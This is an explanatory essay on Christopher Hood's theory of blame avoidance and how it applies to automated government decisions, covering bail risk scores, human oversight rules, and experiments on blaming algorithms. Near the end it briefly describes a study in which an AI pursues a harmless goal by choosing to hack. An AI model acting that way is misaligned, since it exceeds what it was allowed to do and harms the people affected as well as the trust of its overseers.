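# Christopher Hood's The Blame Game and blame avoidance in automated government decisions

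## What does Hood say about how officials avoid blame?

Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* is a 2011 book about how people in government avoid blame and how their efforts affect public services. In this literature, blame means holding someone responsible for a harm that people see as avoidable. Blame avoidance is any action meant to prevent, limit or redirect blame, before or after something goes wrong. An officeholder is anyone with a public post who can attract blame, from a minister to a front-line worker. Hood described three strategies that officeholders use. They can change how people see the event, arrange for someone else to be formally responsible, or choose policies and procedures that give critics little to attack. Later scholars have applied this scheme to automated decisions, which are decisions that software makes or that a person bases on a score or recommendation from software.

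Hood, who died in January 2025, held the Gladstone Chair of Government at Oxford and was best known for naming "New Public Management", the movement to bring private-sector methods into government. Page and McLean (2025) report in *Christopher Hood*, a memoir for the British Academy, that he made blame the subject of his inaugural lecture at Oxford in 2001. By 2007 he had identified three common types of blame-avoidance strategy in *What happens when transparency meets blame-avoidance?*, an article on how the wish to escape blame conflicts with demands for open government. In *The Blame Game*, he set out to analyse how blame avoidance shapes politics and organisations, and which strategies people at each level can use. Page and McLean judge that the book mostly categorises and describes those strategies. It illustrates them with many examples more than it tests a theory.

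### Why officials fear blame

Hood built on a 1986 article, "The Politics of Blame Avoidance", by the political scientist Kent Weaver. According to Hansson's summary in *Blame Avoidance in Government Communication* (2016), Weaver argued that politicians choosing a policy may want to do good whatever voters think, to please voters and claim the credit, or merely to avoid giving voters a reason to punish them at the next election. Weaver held that fear of blame often outweighs the hope of credit. Politicians who lose office cannot pursue their other goals, so avoiding blame comes first.

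Blame avoidance stems from negativity bias, the tendency to give losses and failures more weight than equal gains and successes. Weaver took the idea from psychological research on choice, notably by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. If voters have this bias, a politician who takes £100 a year from one group and gives £100 to another should expect more anger than thanks. Weaver expected blame avoidance to grow when money is short and governments have to impose losses, when voters judge a government on its performance instead of staying loyal to a party, and when interest groups get better at blaming.

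Weaver's article was about politicians, but Hood extended its argument to unelected officials at every level of government, and called blame avoidance a "political and bureaucratic imperative". He did not claim that it explains everything officials do. Andrew Massey, who reviewed the book for the London School of Economics, notes that Hood also allowed for credit-claiming, and expected blame avoidance wherever officials have both a motive and an opportunity for it. The motive is strong when officeholders have careers to protect and when other people stand to gain by accusing them.

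Blame requires people to see a harm as avoidable and to see some person or body as responsible for it. Officials can defend themselves by disputing either point. Suppose a city council pays a private firm to visit frail people at home. The firm misses several visits, and an elderly man ends up in hospital. The council leader can argue that the man would have fallen ill anyway, so the harm was unavoidable. Or the leader can concede that the missed visits harmed the man but say that the visits were the firm's job.

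### The players and their quarrels

Hood called people who blame others "blame makers" and the people they blame "blame takers", terms that Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) adopt from him. The same person is often both, since passing blame on means accusing somebody else.

In a review of *The Blame Game*, Boerbaitz lists four groups of players. Hood called those at the top, such as elected leaders and heads of agencies, the "top bananas". Front-line staff, such as social workers, bus drivers and police officers, deal with the public directly. Middle managers, auditors, inspectors and contractors are between these two groups, and this middle group includes the care firm. The fourth group is outside government and consists of the patients, clients, interest groups and journalists who do much of the blaming.

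These groups' interests conflict because an arrangement that protects one group tends to expose another. The council leader is safest if the contract makes the firm responsible. The firm's managers are safest if a single care worker ignored her instructions, and the care worker is safest if she followed instructions that someone else wrote. The man's family wants to know which person was to blame. According to Hood, front-line workers suspect that the people above them "will naturally want to place the blame firmly at the door of the individual". He described middle managers as the "meat in the sandwich". In Massey's account, they are caught between politicians who want credit and professionals who want to avoid blame.

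Hansson points out that leaders face media attention but have the most resources for handling blame. Middle-ranking officials may never meet a journalist and worry more about blame from their own superiors.

### Presentational strategies

A presentational strategy is an attempt to avoid blame by using argument, excuse, distraction or silence to change how people see an event. Hansson takes four variants of this strategy from *The Blame Game*.

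The first way to avoid blame is to win the argument. An officeholder may deny the problem altogether (every visit took place), deny part of it (one visit in a thousand went wrong), or deny it while attacking the accuser. An officeholder who makes an excuse admits at least some of the harm but rejects responsibility, for example by saying that snow closed the roads. One who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies the harm, or even claims credit, for example by saying that shorter visits let the council help twice as many people. Hood's studies of exam failures tested whether officeholders under criticism retreat in stages, first denying the problem, then denying responsibility, and finally admitting both.

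Hansson analyses a denial by the British government. On 9 January 2012 *The Times* published an investigation, based on National Audit Office data, under the headline "Whitehall waste: the £31 billion cost of failure". Two days later the Cabinet Office answered with a news release entitled "Eradicating waste in Whitehall saves £3.75 billion", which turned a story about a government wasting money into one about a government saving it. Elston and colleagues (2025) summarise the current theory, which is partly Hood's, that a denial fails quickly if it contradicts plain evidence, and that a government with a record of denials may find that nobody believes the next one.

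Drawing a line means apologising early in the hope of disarming critics. For example, a council leader might visit a hospital, apologise and promise a review. This can win sympathy, but superiors may treat the apology as a confession and dismiss the person who made it, and critics may ask for more.

Changing the subject moves public attention elsewhere. Hood noted that big sports events and public holidays are convenient moments for releasing embarrassing news, so the council might publish its review of the missed visits on the eve of a cup final. Keeping a low profile means giving critics as little as possible to use. The council can withhold the contract on grounds of commercial confidentiality, or say nothing at all, which Hood called "lying doggo". It can also privately offer a local editor favours or make threats.

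### Agency strategies

Officials who use an agency strategy try to avoid blame by making someone else formally responsible. The basic choice, which Hood had already described in the published version of his 2001 lecture, is between direct control and delegation. A council that employs its own care workers will have trouble denying responsibility for a missed visit, but one that contracts the service out can blame the firm.

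Hansson outlines several forms of delegation. Leaders can hand troublesome tasks to subordinates or outside bodies, who then serve as "lightning rods" for blame, as the care firm does. They can reorganise, so that it becomes unclear who had the duty and the means to prevent a failure. By the time an inquiry into the missed visits begins, the department that signed the contract may no longer exist. They can also spread the risk through a partnership. If the council, the local hospital and the firm run home care through a joint board, each can blame the other two. Finally, they can leave a service to market forces. If the council gives each family a budget and a list of approved firms, a bad outcome looks like the result of the family's choice of firm.

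Delegation helps officials avoid blame because it can separate formal responsibility from practical influence. Senior people's decisions about budgets, training and operating rules can contribute to accidents much further down, and markets and contracts give those senior people what Massey calls a veneer of deniability. In the example, the council might have set a price per visit so low that the firm could not afford spare staff, yet the contract would still require the firm to make every visit.

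An officeholder who delegates a service gives up much of the credit if it goes well. Hinterleitner and Sager treat this as the main trade-off in avoiding blame ahead of time, and they expect officeholders to accept it most willingly in fields where crises are common and voters notice only failures. Officeholders also need formal authority to delegate, and the intended recipients may resist.

### Policy strategies

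In a policy strategy, officials try to avoid blame by choosing policies or procedures that remove discretion or attract little criticism. This changes what work is done and how, unlike an agency strategy, which changes who does it.

Protocolization is the variant that matters most for automated decisions. Officials follow a fixed procedure so that they can point to it later. Hood wrote that "formulae, algorithms, computer programs, best practice guidelines, or other kinds of rules" replace common sense and professional judgement. The care worker gets a checklist for each visit and ticks every box. If the man falls ill after a visit, she can show that she followed the checklist, and the firm can show that it gave her one.

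Farrow (2024), in *Processes of risk and blame in a police organisation*, observed this during about 700 hours of fieldwork in a UK police force. The force's domestic violence policy required officers to consider an arrest and record a full rationale for their decision. It also included a ten-point investigation plan and required visits to at least three houses on each side of the address. Farrow interprets such rules as protecting both the force and the officer from blame. Following Hood, she argues that an officer who departs from the procedure will be blamed instead of the force, because the force did provide one. There is also a reasonable case for the rules, since national police guidance describes unstructured personal judgement as the least accurate way to grade risk. Because a rule can protect both victims and the people who wrote it, its existence does not show why they wrote it.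 Boerbaitz raises the same objection about hidden motives against Hood's book as a whole.

Herding means acting in a group so that no one stands out. A council might copy the contract that every neighbouring council uses, or take the decision in a committee of twelve. If the service fails, the failure then looks ordinary. Hansson observes that herding may do less to prevent blame than to make it seem less targeted.

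Individualization instead places the risk on particular people. The firm gives each care worker a personal target for completed visits, and when visits are missed, it dismisses the worker who fell short. This strategy exposes the worker to blame, so one needs to know whom a strategy serves to make sense of it.

The last variant, abstinence, is to stop doing whatever might attract blame. The council ends home visits, stops giving families advice that might turn out wrong, or keeps no written record of its meetings with the firm. Some bodies can hardly use this approach. Farrow notes that the police, as an emergency service with a growing list of duties, cannot simply withdraw from dangerous work, and she suggests that they therefore rely more on protocols.

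### Before a failure and after it

Agency and policy strategies protect an officeholder from a particular failure only if they are in place before it. If the council still employs the care workers when the man reaches hospital, it cannot then hand the service to a firm and blame the firm for what has already happened. Nor can it produce a checklist that nobody had. Officials can use presentational strategies after a failure, though they can also prepare them in advance by rehearsing answers or writing rules on what staff may say to the press.

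Hinterleitner and Sager turned this difference in timing into a distinction between anticipatory and reactive blame avoidance. A 2005 paper by Hood and Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan had pointed towards this distinction, but *The Blame Game* describes both kinds of behaviour without making it explicit. In Hinterleitner and Sager's model, an officeholder faces two successive decisions. Before anything has gone wrong, the officeholder tries to lower the chance that an event will attract blame and to prepare a good position in case it does. The model assigns policy strategies mainly to lowering that chance and agency strategies to preparing the position. Once blame is public, the officeholder tries to escape it or, failing that, to limit the damage to a career or reputation.

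The two stages require different kinds of research. Anyone can follow a row about missed visits in newspapers and council meetings. But officials may have decided to contract the service out years earlier, in a private meeting, with savings as the stated reason.

### When blame avoidance does good

Hood thought that blame, and the effort to escape it, could do good as well as harm. Blaming can help establish who is responsible. Massey notes in a review of the book that fear of blame also discourages people from bending health and safety rules or covering up corruption.

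Hood proposed judging presentational strategies by how far they draw citizens into serious argument about the merits of a decision and whether they clarify "where fault lies", a test that Hansson quotes. Trying to win the argument generally passes. If the council leader says that the firm broke its contract, and the firm replies that the council paid for only fifteen minutes a visit, the public learns two things it did not know. Changing the subject and keeping a low profile fail because they stop the argument before anyone learns anything. The test does not measure whether an officeholder is sincere, and a self-serving public argument can do more good than well-meant silence.

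Agency strategies can also deflect blame and do some good at the same time. Boerbaitz gives the case of an agency head who responds to a failure by handing some powers to an advisory board. Hood argued that it is sometimes a false choice to ask whether the purpose was to deflect blame or to improve the agency, because the board can do both. Contracting out home care can be read the same way. A council that wants to be able to blame the firm has a reason to write down exactly what the firm must do, and a precise contract also helps a family find out who failed.

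Officials' defences against blame do harm when they leave nobody to answer for a failure. Hood wrote about losing track of who is accountable, and about the frustration of dealing with organisations whose procedures seem to ensure that no one is responsible for anything. He also thought that blame avoidance makes officials handle risk inflexibly and unintelligently. For example, a care worker may find a man shivering because his boiler is broken, but have no box for that on her checklist. Her safest way to avoid blame may be to complete the list and leave.

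The book's discussion of the digital age covers websites and e-mail, which Hood examines as new areas for blame avoidance alongside the old ones. His definition of protocolization also includes computer programs among the kinds of rule that can replace an official's judgement.

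## How can an automated decision help an official avoid blame?

Later scholars worked out what Hood's remark about computer programs means for automated decisions. They have written a great deal about judges deciding whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Many American judges making this decision see a risk score, which uses facts such as age and criminal record to estimate the chance that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again.

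Suppose a county has bought its score from a private company. The best-known product of this kind is COMPAS, which Equivant (formerly Northpointe) sells to courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, notes that the firm publishes little about how COMPAS works. A judge who uses such a score can use all three of Hood's strategies, although two of them conflict with each other.

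### The score as a procedure

Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021), in *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, cite Hood to argue that relying on a score is a policy strategy, because it changes how the judge decides. They start from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where a person does not know what will happen but can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where the odds are unknown too. A judge without a score faces uncertainty and falls back on standard procedures and the opinions of psychologists and social workers. A score gives the judge odds. If the defendant later commits a crime, the judge can point to the score, and Hartmann and Wenzelburger write that for such an official "blame avoidance is almost perfect". They expected officials to depart from scores rarely, because an official who does so is again personally exposed to blame.

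Researchers looked for this behaviour in Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, which adopted COMPAS in 2009. The assessment has 137 questions and sorts people into low, medium and high risk. One practitioner told them that judges now begin by asking whether anyone has done a COMPAS assessment, and that a lawyer who skipped it had "better have a reason". This is close to Hood's protocolization, because skipping the step now requires an explanation.

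The interviews, however, gave no clear evidence that practitioners used COMPAS to avoid blame. They praised it for giving them better information, and none explicitly mentioned protection from blame. Hartmann and Wenzelburger interviewed only six people and did not ask about blame directly because the subject was sensitive. They concede that interviewees may not have wanted to admit to avoiding blame. Some answers fit either motive. One interviewee liked being able to say "I utilized the information that is available to me", which expresses relief from uncertainty but is also what an official would want to tell an inquiry.

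Courts also have a legitimate reason to use scores. In a simulation described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a well-built algorithm could have cut the number of defendants in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

### Why following the score is safer

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Law*, the legal scholar Harry Surden (2019) explained why a judge might follow a risk score even when she doubts it. If she releases a defendant with a high score and the defendant then commits a crime, the record contains what looks like a precise warning that she ignored. Surden concluded that the "safer route" is to adopt the recommendation, in a passage that Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) quote in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. He also worried that a number can look exact without having a clear practical meaning.

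Some invented numbers show how the incentive works. Suppose that 10% of defendants like this one would reoffend after release. If the judge releases him against the score and he reoffends, she gets 10 units of blame. If she releases him with the score's support, she gets only 4, because some of the blame goes to whoever supplied the score. Her expected blame is the chance of a crime multiplied by the blame that would follow it. That makes 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 for releasing against the score, and 0.10 × 4 = 0.4 for releasing with it. The defendant is equally dangerous in both cases. (Whether the public really blames a judge less for following a score is a question for experiments.)

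A judge who detains a defendant risks almost no blame. A defendant in jail cannot commit the crime the judge feared, so nobody can tell whether the detention was needless. A judge who cared only about blame would detain everybody, including people with low scores. But judges also have reasons to release people. The law requires them to set the lowest bail that will protect the public and bring the defendant back to court, and they may think it unjust to jail someone who is probably harmless. Suppose that, for one judge, these reasons together weigh as much as 0.5 units of blame. She will then release a defendant against the score only if his chance of reoffending is below 5%, since 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If the score supports release, she will release anyone whose chance is below 12.5%, since 0.125 × 4 = 0.5. For defendants between those two figures, she will follow the recommendation.

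### The Kentucky bail study

The economist Alex Albright (2025) tested a similar model in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, using about 131,000 initial bail decisions that Kentucky judges made between March 2011 and June 2013. Court officers scored each defendant on a checklist, where 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. An officer then telephoned a judge, who could hear the risk level and decided within a few minutes.

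In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The scoring method stayed the same, and judges could already learn a defendant's risk level. If recommendations matter only because they tell judges how risky a defendant is, the law should have changed nothing. If they also make mistakes less damaging to judges, releases without money bail should have risen for the low-risk and moderate-risk groups.

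Before the law, about 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants received bail without a money condition. Afterwards the rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about half. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been responding to new information.

Albright dealt with this problem in two ways. First, she compared defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points, who were almost equally risky. The gap in their rates of lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 after it, so the recommendation seemed to add 6.2. She used another cut-off in the scores to estimate that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she put the effect at 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or a 30–40% increase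 in lenient bail for defendants near the line. Second, she looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these people were low risk, but their rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

These results are good evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges, but weaker evidence that it worked by reducing blame, because the court data cover bail decisions and not complaints, press coverage or judges' fears. The recommendation came from the state legislature, and some judges may have followed it because they thought they should do what the legislature wanted. Albright offers anecdotes in support of the blame explanation. Judges in New York routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law required it. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal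 over low bail for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

Kentucky also differs from the imagined county because a state agency built the score and elected legislators decided how judges should use it. A judge can probably avoid blame more easily by pointing to a statute than to a company's product.

### Why judges still override scores

Judges often override risk scores, which we would not expect if doing so were very dangerous for them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, with 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time. The score made no significant difference to how often judges wrongly released or detained people. The reviewers conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges so far, and they find no sign that judges rely on them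 too much.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants and detain them instead. Detention exposes a judge to little blame, which explains some of these overrides. In the invented example, the judge who detains reduces expected blame from 0.4 units to almost none. Surden's argument concerns overrides toward leniency, which also happen. Researchers found that judges gave more lenient sentences than a score indicated partly because of a defendant's age, marital status and employment, so fear of blame is evidently one influence among several.

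Researchers can also look for it around elections, which change how closely the public watches a judge but not which defendants the judge sees. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial changed little. This fits Surden's argument, but judges who merely wanted to look tough before an election might behave the same way.

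### Who is responsible for the score?

The score also helps officials use an agency strategy, because it adds parties who can share formal responsibility. The company designed the score, the county chose and bought it, and the judge signed the order. After a bad release, the judge can say she relied on the tool the county gave her. The county can say it bought a respected product and left every decision to a judge. The company can say it only supplied advice. In its guidance for COMPAS, which Green quotes, Northpointe tells agencies that staff "should be encouraged to use their professional judgment" and override the score where appropriate.

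In a 1996 article, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, argues that machine learning has made the problem worse. One group frames the task and picks the data, another chooses and trains the model, and a third monitors it in use. Any of them may rely on components that other companies built. As a result, it can be hard to make any one person answer for a decision that many contributed to. Nissenbaum also observed that software companies write terms of service that let them own a product while denying liability for it.

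Green argues that human oversight, a popular safeguard, pushes responsibility downwards. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on its use with government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them assume that a person can catch the software's mistakes. Green reviews research suggesting that people often defer to software when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right, and that training does not fully correct this.

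If he is correct, an oversight rule does little to prevent errors but still leaves someone to blame for them. Agency leaders and vendors can then promote an algorithm as more accurate than people and, when it fails, say that a person was supposed to check it. The Austrian employment service, for instance, has praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get. When critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion".

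Green's clearest case comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief also blamed them, citing "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and noting that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they had put into use a system that the chief himself admitted was wrong 96% of the time. To place responsibility on the people who choose such systems, Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval before using it.

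The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the detective's position a "moral crumple zone", meaning a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studies several accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, whereas here the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and the technology is protected, as EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains in its account of her work. This can happen by accident. It counts as an agency strategy in Hood's sense only if somebody arranged it to escape blame, and Green's evidence is mostly about who gets blamed.

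A judge fits Elish's description less well than a detective or a clerk, because a judge has real power to reject the score. In Kentucky, judges could do so with a couple of words, such as "flight risk". But an oversight rule still weakens the protection the score was supposed to give her. The policy strategy works best if she follows the score and says so, but the county's agency strategy depends on her being the one who decides. If she follows a bad score, the county can say she should have used her judgement, and if she overrides a good one, her critics can say she ignored the evidence.

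### "The computer did it"

After something has gone wrong, any of these people can use a presentational strategy and blame the computer, which in Hood's terms is an excuse. Cooper and colleagues trace the idea to Nissenbaum's 1996 article, which called it the computer as scapegoat. Nissenbaum thought the excuse was plausible because computers had taken over tasks once done by people in positions of responsibility, so people looking for a culprit now find a computer. She added that once people have one explanation for an injury, they tend to underestimate the part that other human beings played. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helps to cause the death but has no intentions.

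Cooper and colleagues think machine learning has made this excuse easier to believe. Developers and commentators describe machine learning systems as intelligent, which suggests that the systems act on their own. Cooper and colleagues even object to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms", because it directs attention to the software and away from the people who build, own and run it.

Another excuse is that the harm was unavoidable. Nissenbaum noticed that programmers spoke of bugs as if they were natural hazards. This claim is harder to dismiss when the software is statistical. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy, whose developers can describe each wrong diagnosis as one of the errors they expected. The company that sold the risk score can say much the same. If the score correctly put a defendant's chance of reoffending at 10%, about one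 in ten defendants with that score will reoffend after release, so a single crime doesn't show that the score was wrong. To test the excuse, critics would have to check whether about 10% of all the defendants with that score reoffended. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few studies of these tools report this comparison.

Blaming software differs from the delegation Hood described, because his delegates were people and organisations. A minister can dismiss the head of an agency, and a council can cancel a care firm's contract and demand an apology. Software cannot resign, apologise or be punished. The political scientist Mark Bovens, on whom Cooper and colleagues draw, defines accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain themselves to others who can question, judge and perhaps penalise them. Software cannot be held to account in this way, so the blame must pass to a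 person or an organisation, as it passed to the officers in Detroit, or fade because nobody answers for the harm. The county could stop using the score, but people would then ask who had bought it.

An official who blames software may also face less of a rebuttal than one who blames a contractor. A care firm accused by a council leader can defend itself, and the public learns from the dispute. When a judge blames a risk score, that defense has to come from the company that sold it, which may prefer to keep quiet about how the score works.

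## Does shifting blame to a delegate or a machine work?

Officials may expect a delegate or a risk score to protect them from blame and be wrong. The Kentucky bail study is evidence only of what judges expected, not of how much blame they received. Researchers have tested whether blame-shifting works by tracking newspaper criticism after real failures and by asking people in experiments to judge hypothetical ones.

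### Two exam failures

In *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007) studied two failures in the exams that British school-leavers need for university. In Scotland in 2000, a newly merged exam agency with a new computer system sent incomplete results, or none, to about 16,700 of its 147,000 candidates. In England in 2002, exam boards were accused of moving grade boundaries further than official guidance recommended. After regrading, 1,945 candidates received better overall grades.

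The researchers collected 431 stories from six newspapers in Scotland and 231 from six in England over about 100 days. They rated the coverage on a five-step scale, from general calm to a storm in which even the government's own supporters wanted resignations. They then combined the ratings with the number of stories to calculate a blame level for each day. They also sorted every response by ministers and exam bodies into the three stages of the staged-retreat model: denying the problem, denying responsibility and admitting both.

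The model predicts that officeholders will give up each position only when they can no longer defend it. Ministers loosely followed this pattern. They admitted very early that something was wrong, mainly by announcing inquiries, and later went back to playing the problem down. But they fully admitted responsibility only after trying other responses, 14 days into the press storm in Scotland and 18 days in England. The exam bodies fitted the model less well. The Scottish agency apologised from the outset and its chief executive resigned on the third day, while the English regulator never accepted responsibility.

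Hood and his colleagues then estimated whether each ministerial response changed the next day's blame. A big story tends to run for several days and then fade, so blame might fall after an apology even if the apology had no effect. To account for this, they modelled each day's blame as the sum of blame carried over from the day before, the effect of any response, and random variation. About 86% of any unusually high blame carried over to the next day in England, and about 58% in Scotland.

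None of the eleven Scottish responses tested had a detectable effect. In England, seven of twelve did. Blame rose by 29 and 34 points after the education minister, Estelle Morris, issued quick rebuttals on days 35 and 36. It fell by 9 to 44 points after the other five responses. Four included a remedy, such as an independent inquiry or help for students who had lost university places, although in three of the four Morris also denied the accusations against her. The fifth was a counter-attack on the head of the exam regulator, whom she had just dismissed.

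Remedies did not reliably reduce blame, however. Morris offered a remedy in seven of the twelve responses, and blame fell after four of them, rose after one and did not detectably change after two. Across all twelve responses, both rises and three of the falls came within the same six days, so the estimates may partly reflect one story peaking and dying down. Her resignation on day 71 made no detectable difference to the next day's coverage.

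The study also counts against the idea that delegation protects ministers. English ministers had more bodies to blame, because several boards ran the exams and a separate regulator supervised them. Scottish ministers had a single agency, whose head was gone within days. Yet the English minister resigned, while the Scottish education minister moved to another department. Dismissing the regulator's head did not measurably reduce blame the next day, and he responded with damaging allegations about ministers' involvement. Two cases cannot show that delegation never helps, and Hood and his colleagues acknowledge that the ministers' personalities might explain some of the difference.

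### Accepting blame in person

A later study, *Reactivity, staged retreat and efficacy in blame avoidance* (Hood, Jennings and Copeland, 2015), applied similar methods to four political scandals in four democracies. The officeholders were blamed personally, so they could less easily blame an agency. They tended to respond actively when blame was high, and to some extent they retreated in stages. Their responses systematically affected the next day's blame only when they made personal statements.

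Newspaper coverage is an imperfect guide to what voters think. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) measured voters' reactions directly in survey experiments, including one with a nationally representative American panel. Some respondents read that an elected executive had accepted responsibility for a crisis, others read that the executive had blamed somebody else, and a control group read neither. Executives who accepted blame kept more support than those who deflected it, apparently because they looked like better leaders. Deflecting blame either made no difference or reduced support. The pattern held when the analysis allowed for party loyalty and the severity of the crisis.

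If this is right, an admission may help an officeholder with voters even if it doesn't improve the next day's news coverage. But these experiments concern what an executive says after a crisis. A judge who follows a risk score has arranged her defence in advance, and people may react to that differently.

### Following an algorithm's advice

Ozer and colleagues tested Surden's claim that following the score is safer for a judge. Each American respondent read one of seven versions of a story in which a judge released a repeat drunk driver on probation and the man then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In one version the judge decided alone. In the other six, the judge had advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both, and either followed advice to grant probation or rejected advice to imprison the man. Respondents rated how much blame the judge and any advisers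 deserved.

The first study pooled two samples, one of 923 people and one of 1,842. Respondents blamed the judge slightly more for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, by about 9% of the length of the scale. A judge who rejected the algorithm's advice got about 6% more blame than one who decided alone. The source of the advice made no significant difference. In a third sample, of 1,423 people, the effects were in the same direction but smaller and not statistically significant. The algorithm probably made little difference to the judge's blame, so these results don't support the large cut in blame assumed in the invented bail example.

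Respondents blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge. The total amount of blame grew, whereas an official who hopes to shift some of it to a machine assumes that the total is fixed.

Ozer and colleagues used the third sample to look for why agreeing with the algorithm affected blame. Some respondents thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had given up the duty to decide, and they blamed the judge more. One said that judges "hold the office". The researchers estimate that this belief accounted for about 66% of the effect of agreeing with the algorithm, but they warn that the estimate is fragile, and the overall effect was small. People with a lot of trust in experts did blame the judge more for rejecting the advice, as Surden feared, but most of the sample did not trust experts enough for this to matter.

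### Handing over the whole task

After its rival Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system for a jump in ticket prices. The president of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) examined whether people can shift blame to machines.

In a laboratory experiment at a German university, 149 participants each solved ten logic puzzles. They then chose whether to let their own answers determine another participant's bonus or to delegate the task. About half could delegate to another person and the rest to an algorithm, which the researchers gave the same error rate as the people in the room. A computer picked one puzzle at random, and the participant whose bonus was at stake received it only if the answer to that puzzle was right.

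The people whose bonuses were at stake then judged the decision. For each possible case they could add up to €4 to the decision-maker's pay or deduct up to €4. The experiment counted money in units worth 10 cents, and these are the average amounts that people added when the answer was wrong:

| Possible delegate | Decision-maker used own answers | Decision-maker delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 7.29 | 8.26 |
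| An algorithm | 8.53 | 12.96 |

People were about 44 cents more generous to someone who had delegated a failed task to an algorithm than to someone who had failed at it personally, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). They were only 10 cents more generous to someone who had delegated it to another person, which could easily be chance. When the answer was right, neither kind of delegation made a significant difference, so delegators did not measurably lose credit for a success.

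Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to machines more easily than to other people. The evidence for that comparison is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because they tested the two differences separately and did not test whether one was larger than the other. The gap between them is about 35 cents. On average, the judges rewarded even people who had failed, so "less blame" in this experiment meant a larger reward.

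### Why the experiments disagree

One possible reason is that Ozer and colleagues asked for opinions, while Feier and colleagues let people change real pay. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, made punishment both real and costly to the punisher. Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice, written by a person or the language model GPT-4, urging one option or the other. A representative sample of 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 points of their own money on punishment, with each point taking three from the decision-maker.

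Selfish decision-makers who had received no advice drew an average of 5.41 points of punishment. Those who had followed selfish advice drew 4.34, about a fifth less, and those who had ignored advice to be generous drew 6.12. Selfish advice from AI protected the people who followed it no better than selfish advice from a person (4.33 points against 4.35). When Leib and colleagues asked how responsibility should be split, evaluators placed slightly less of it on the AI adviser than on the human one. With real money at stake, AI advisers do not seem to absorb more blame than human advisers.

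The design of the comparison may matter more. Leib's evaluators judged every combination of advice and behaviour, and Feier's entered amounts for delegating and not delegating on the same screen. Seeing the cases together encourages people to treat them differently. Ozer's respondents saw one judge and one accident, which is closer to how the public hears about a real failure. The decision-makers' roles also differed, since a judge has a duty to exercise judgement that a participant in a puzzle experiment does not have.

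Full delegation also differs from advice in that the person no longer makes the choice. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which one party sets a harmless goal and another decides to pursue it by hacking. Participants put more blame on whichever party did the hacking, whether person or AI. A machine seems to attract more of the blame when it, rather than its user, chose the harmful act.

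When people see a machine as a subordinate, they may put more of the blame on the person working with it. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 participants. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a human colleague or an AI system, or imagined being that employee. Something then went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, and the story didn't show who had caused it. Participants held the employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI system, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, even when they were judging themselves. One of the studies traced the effect to participants' belief that the AI system had less freedom to act than a person would.

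Nyilasy and colleagues studied banking, but their result also has implications for public agencies. Human oversight rules of the kind Green surveyed describe the software as an assistant and the official as the person in control. If the public accepts that description, officials should expect blaming the software to protect them less than blaming a human colleague would.

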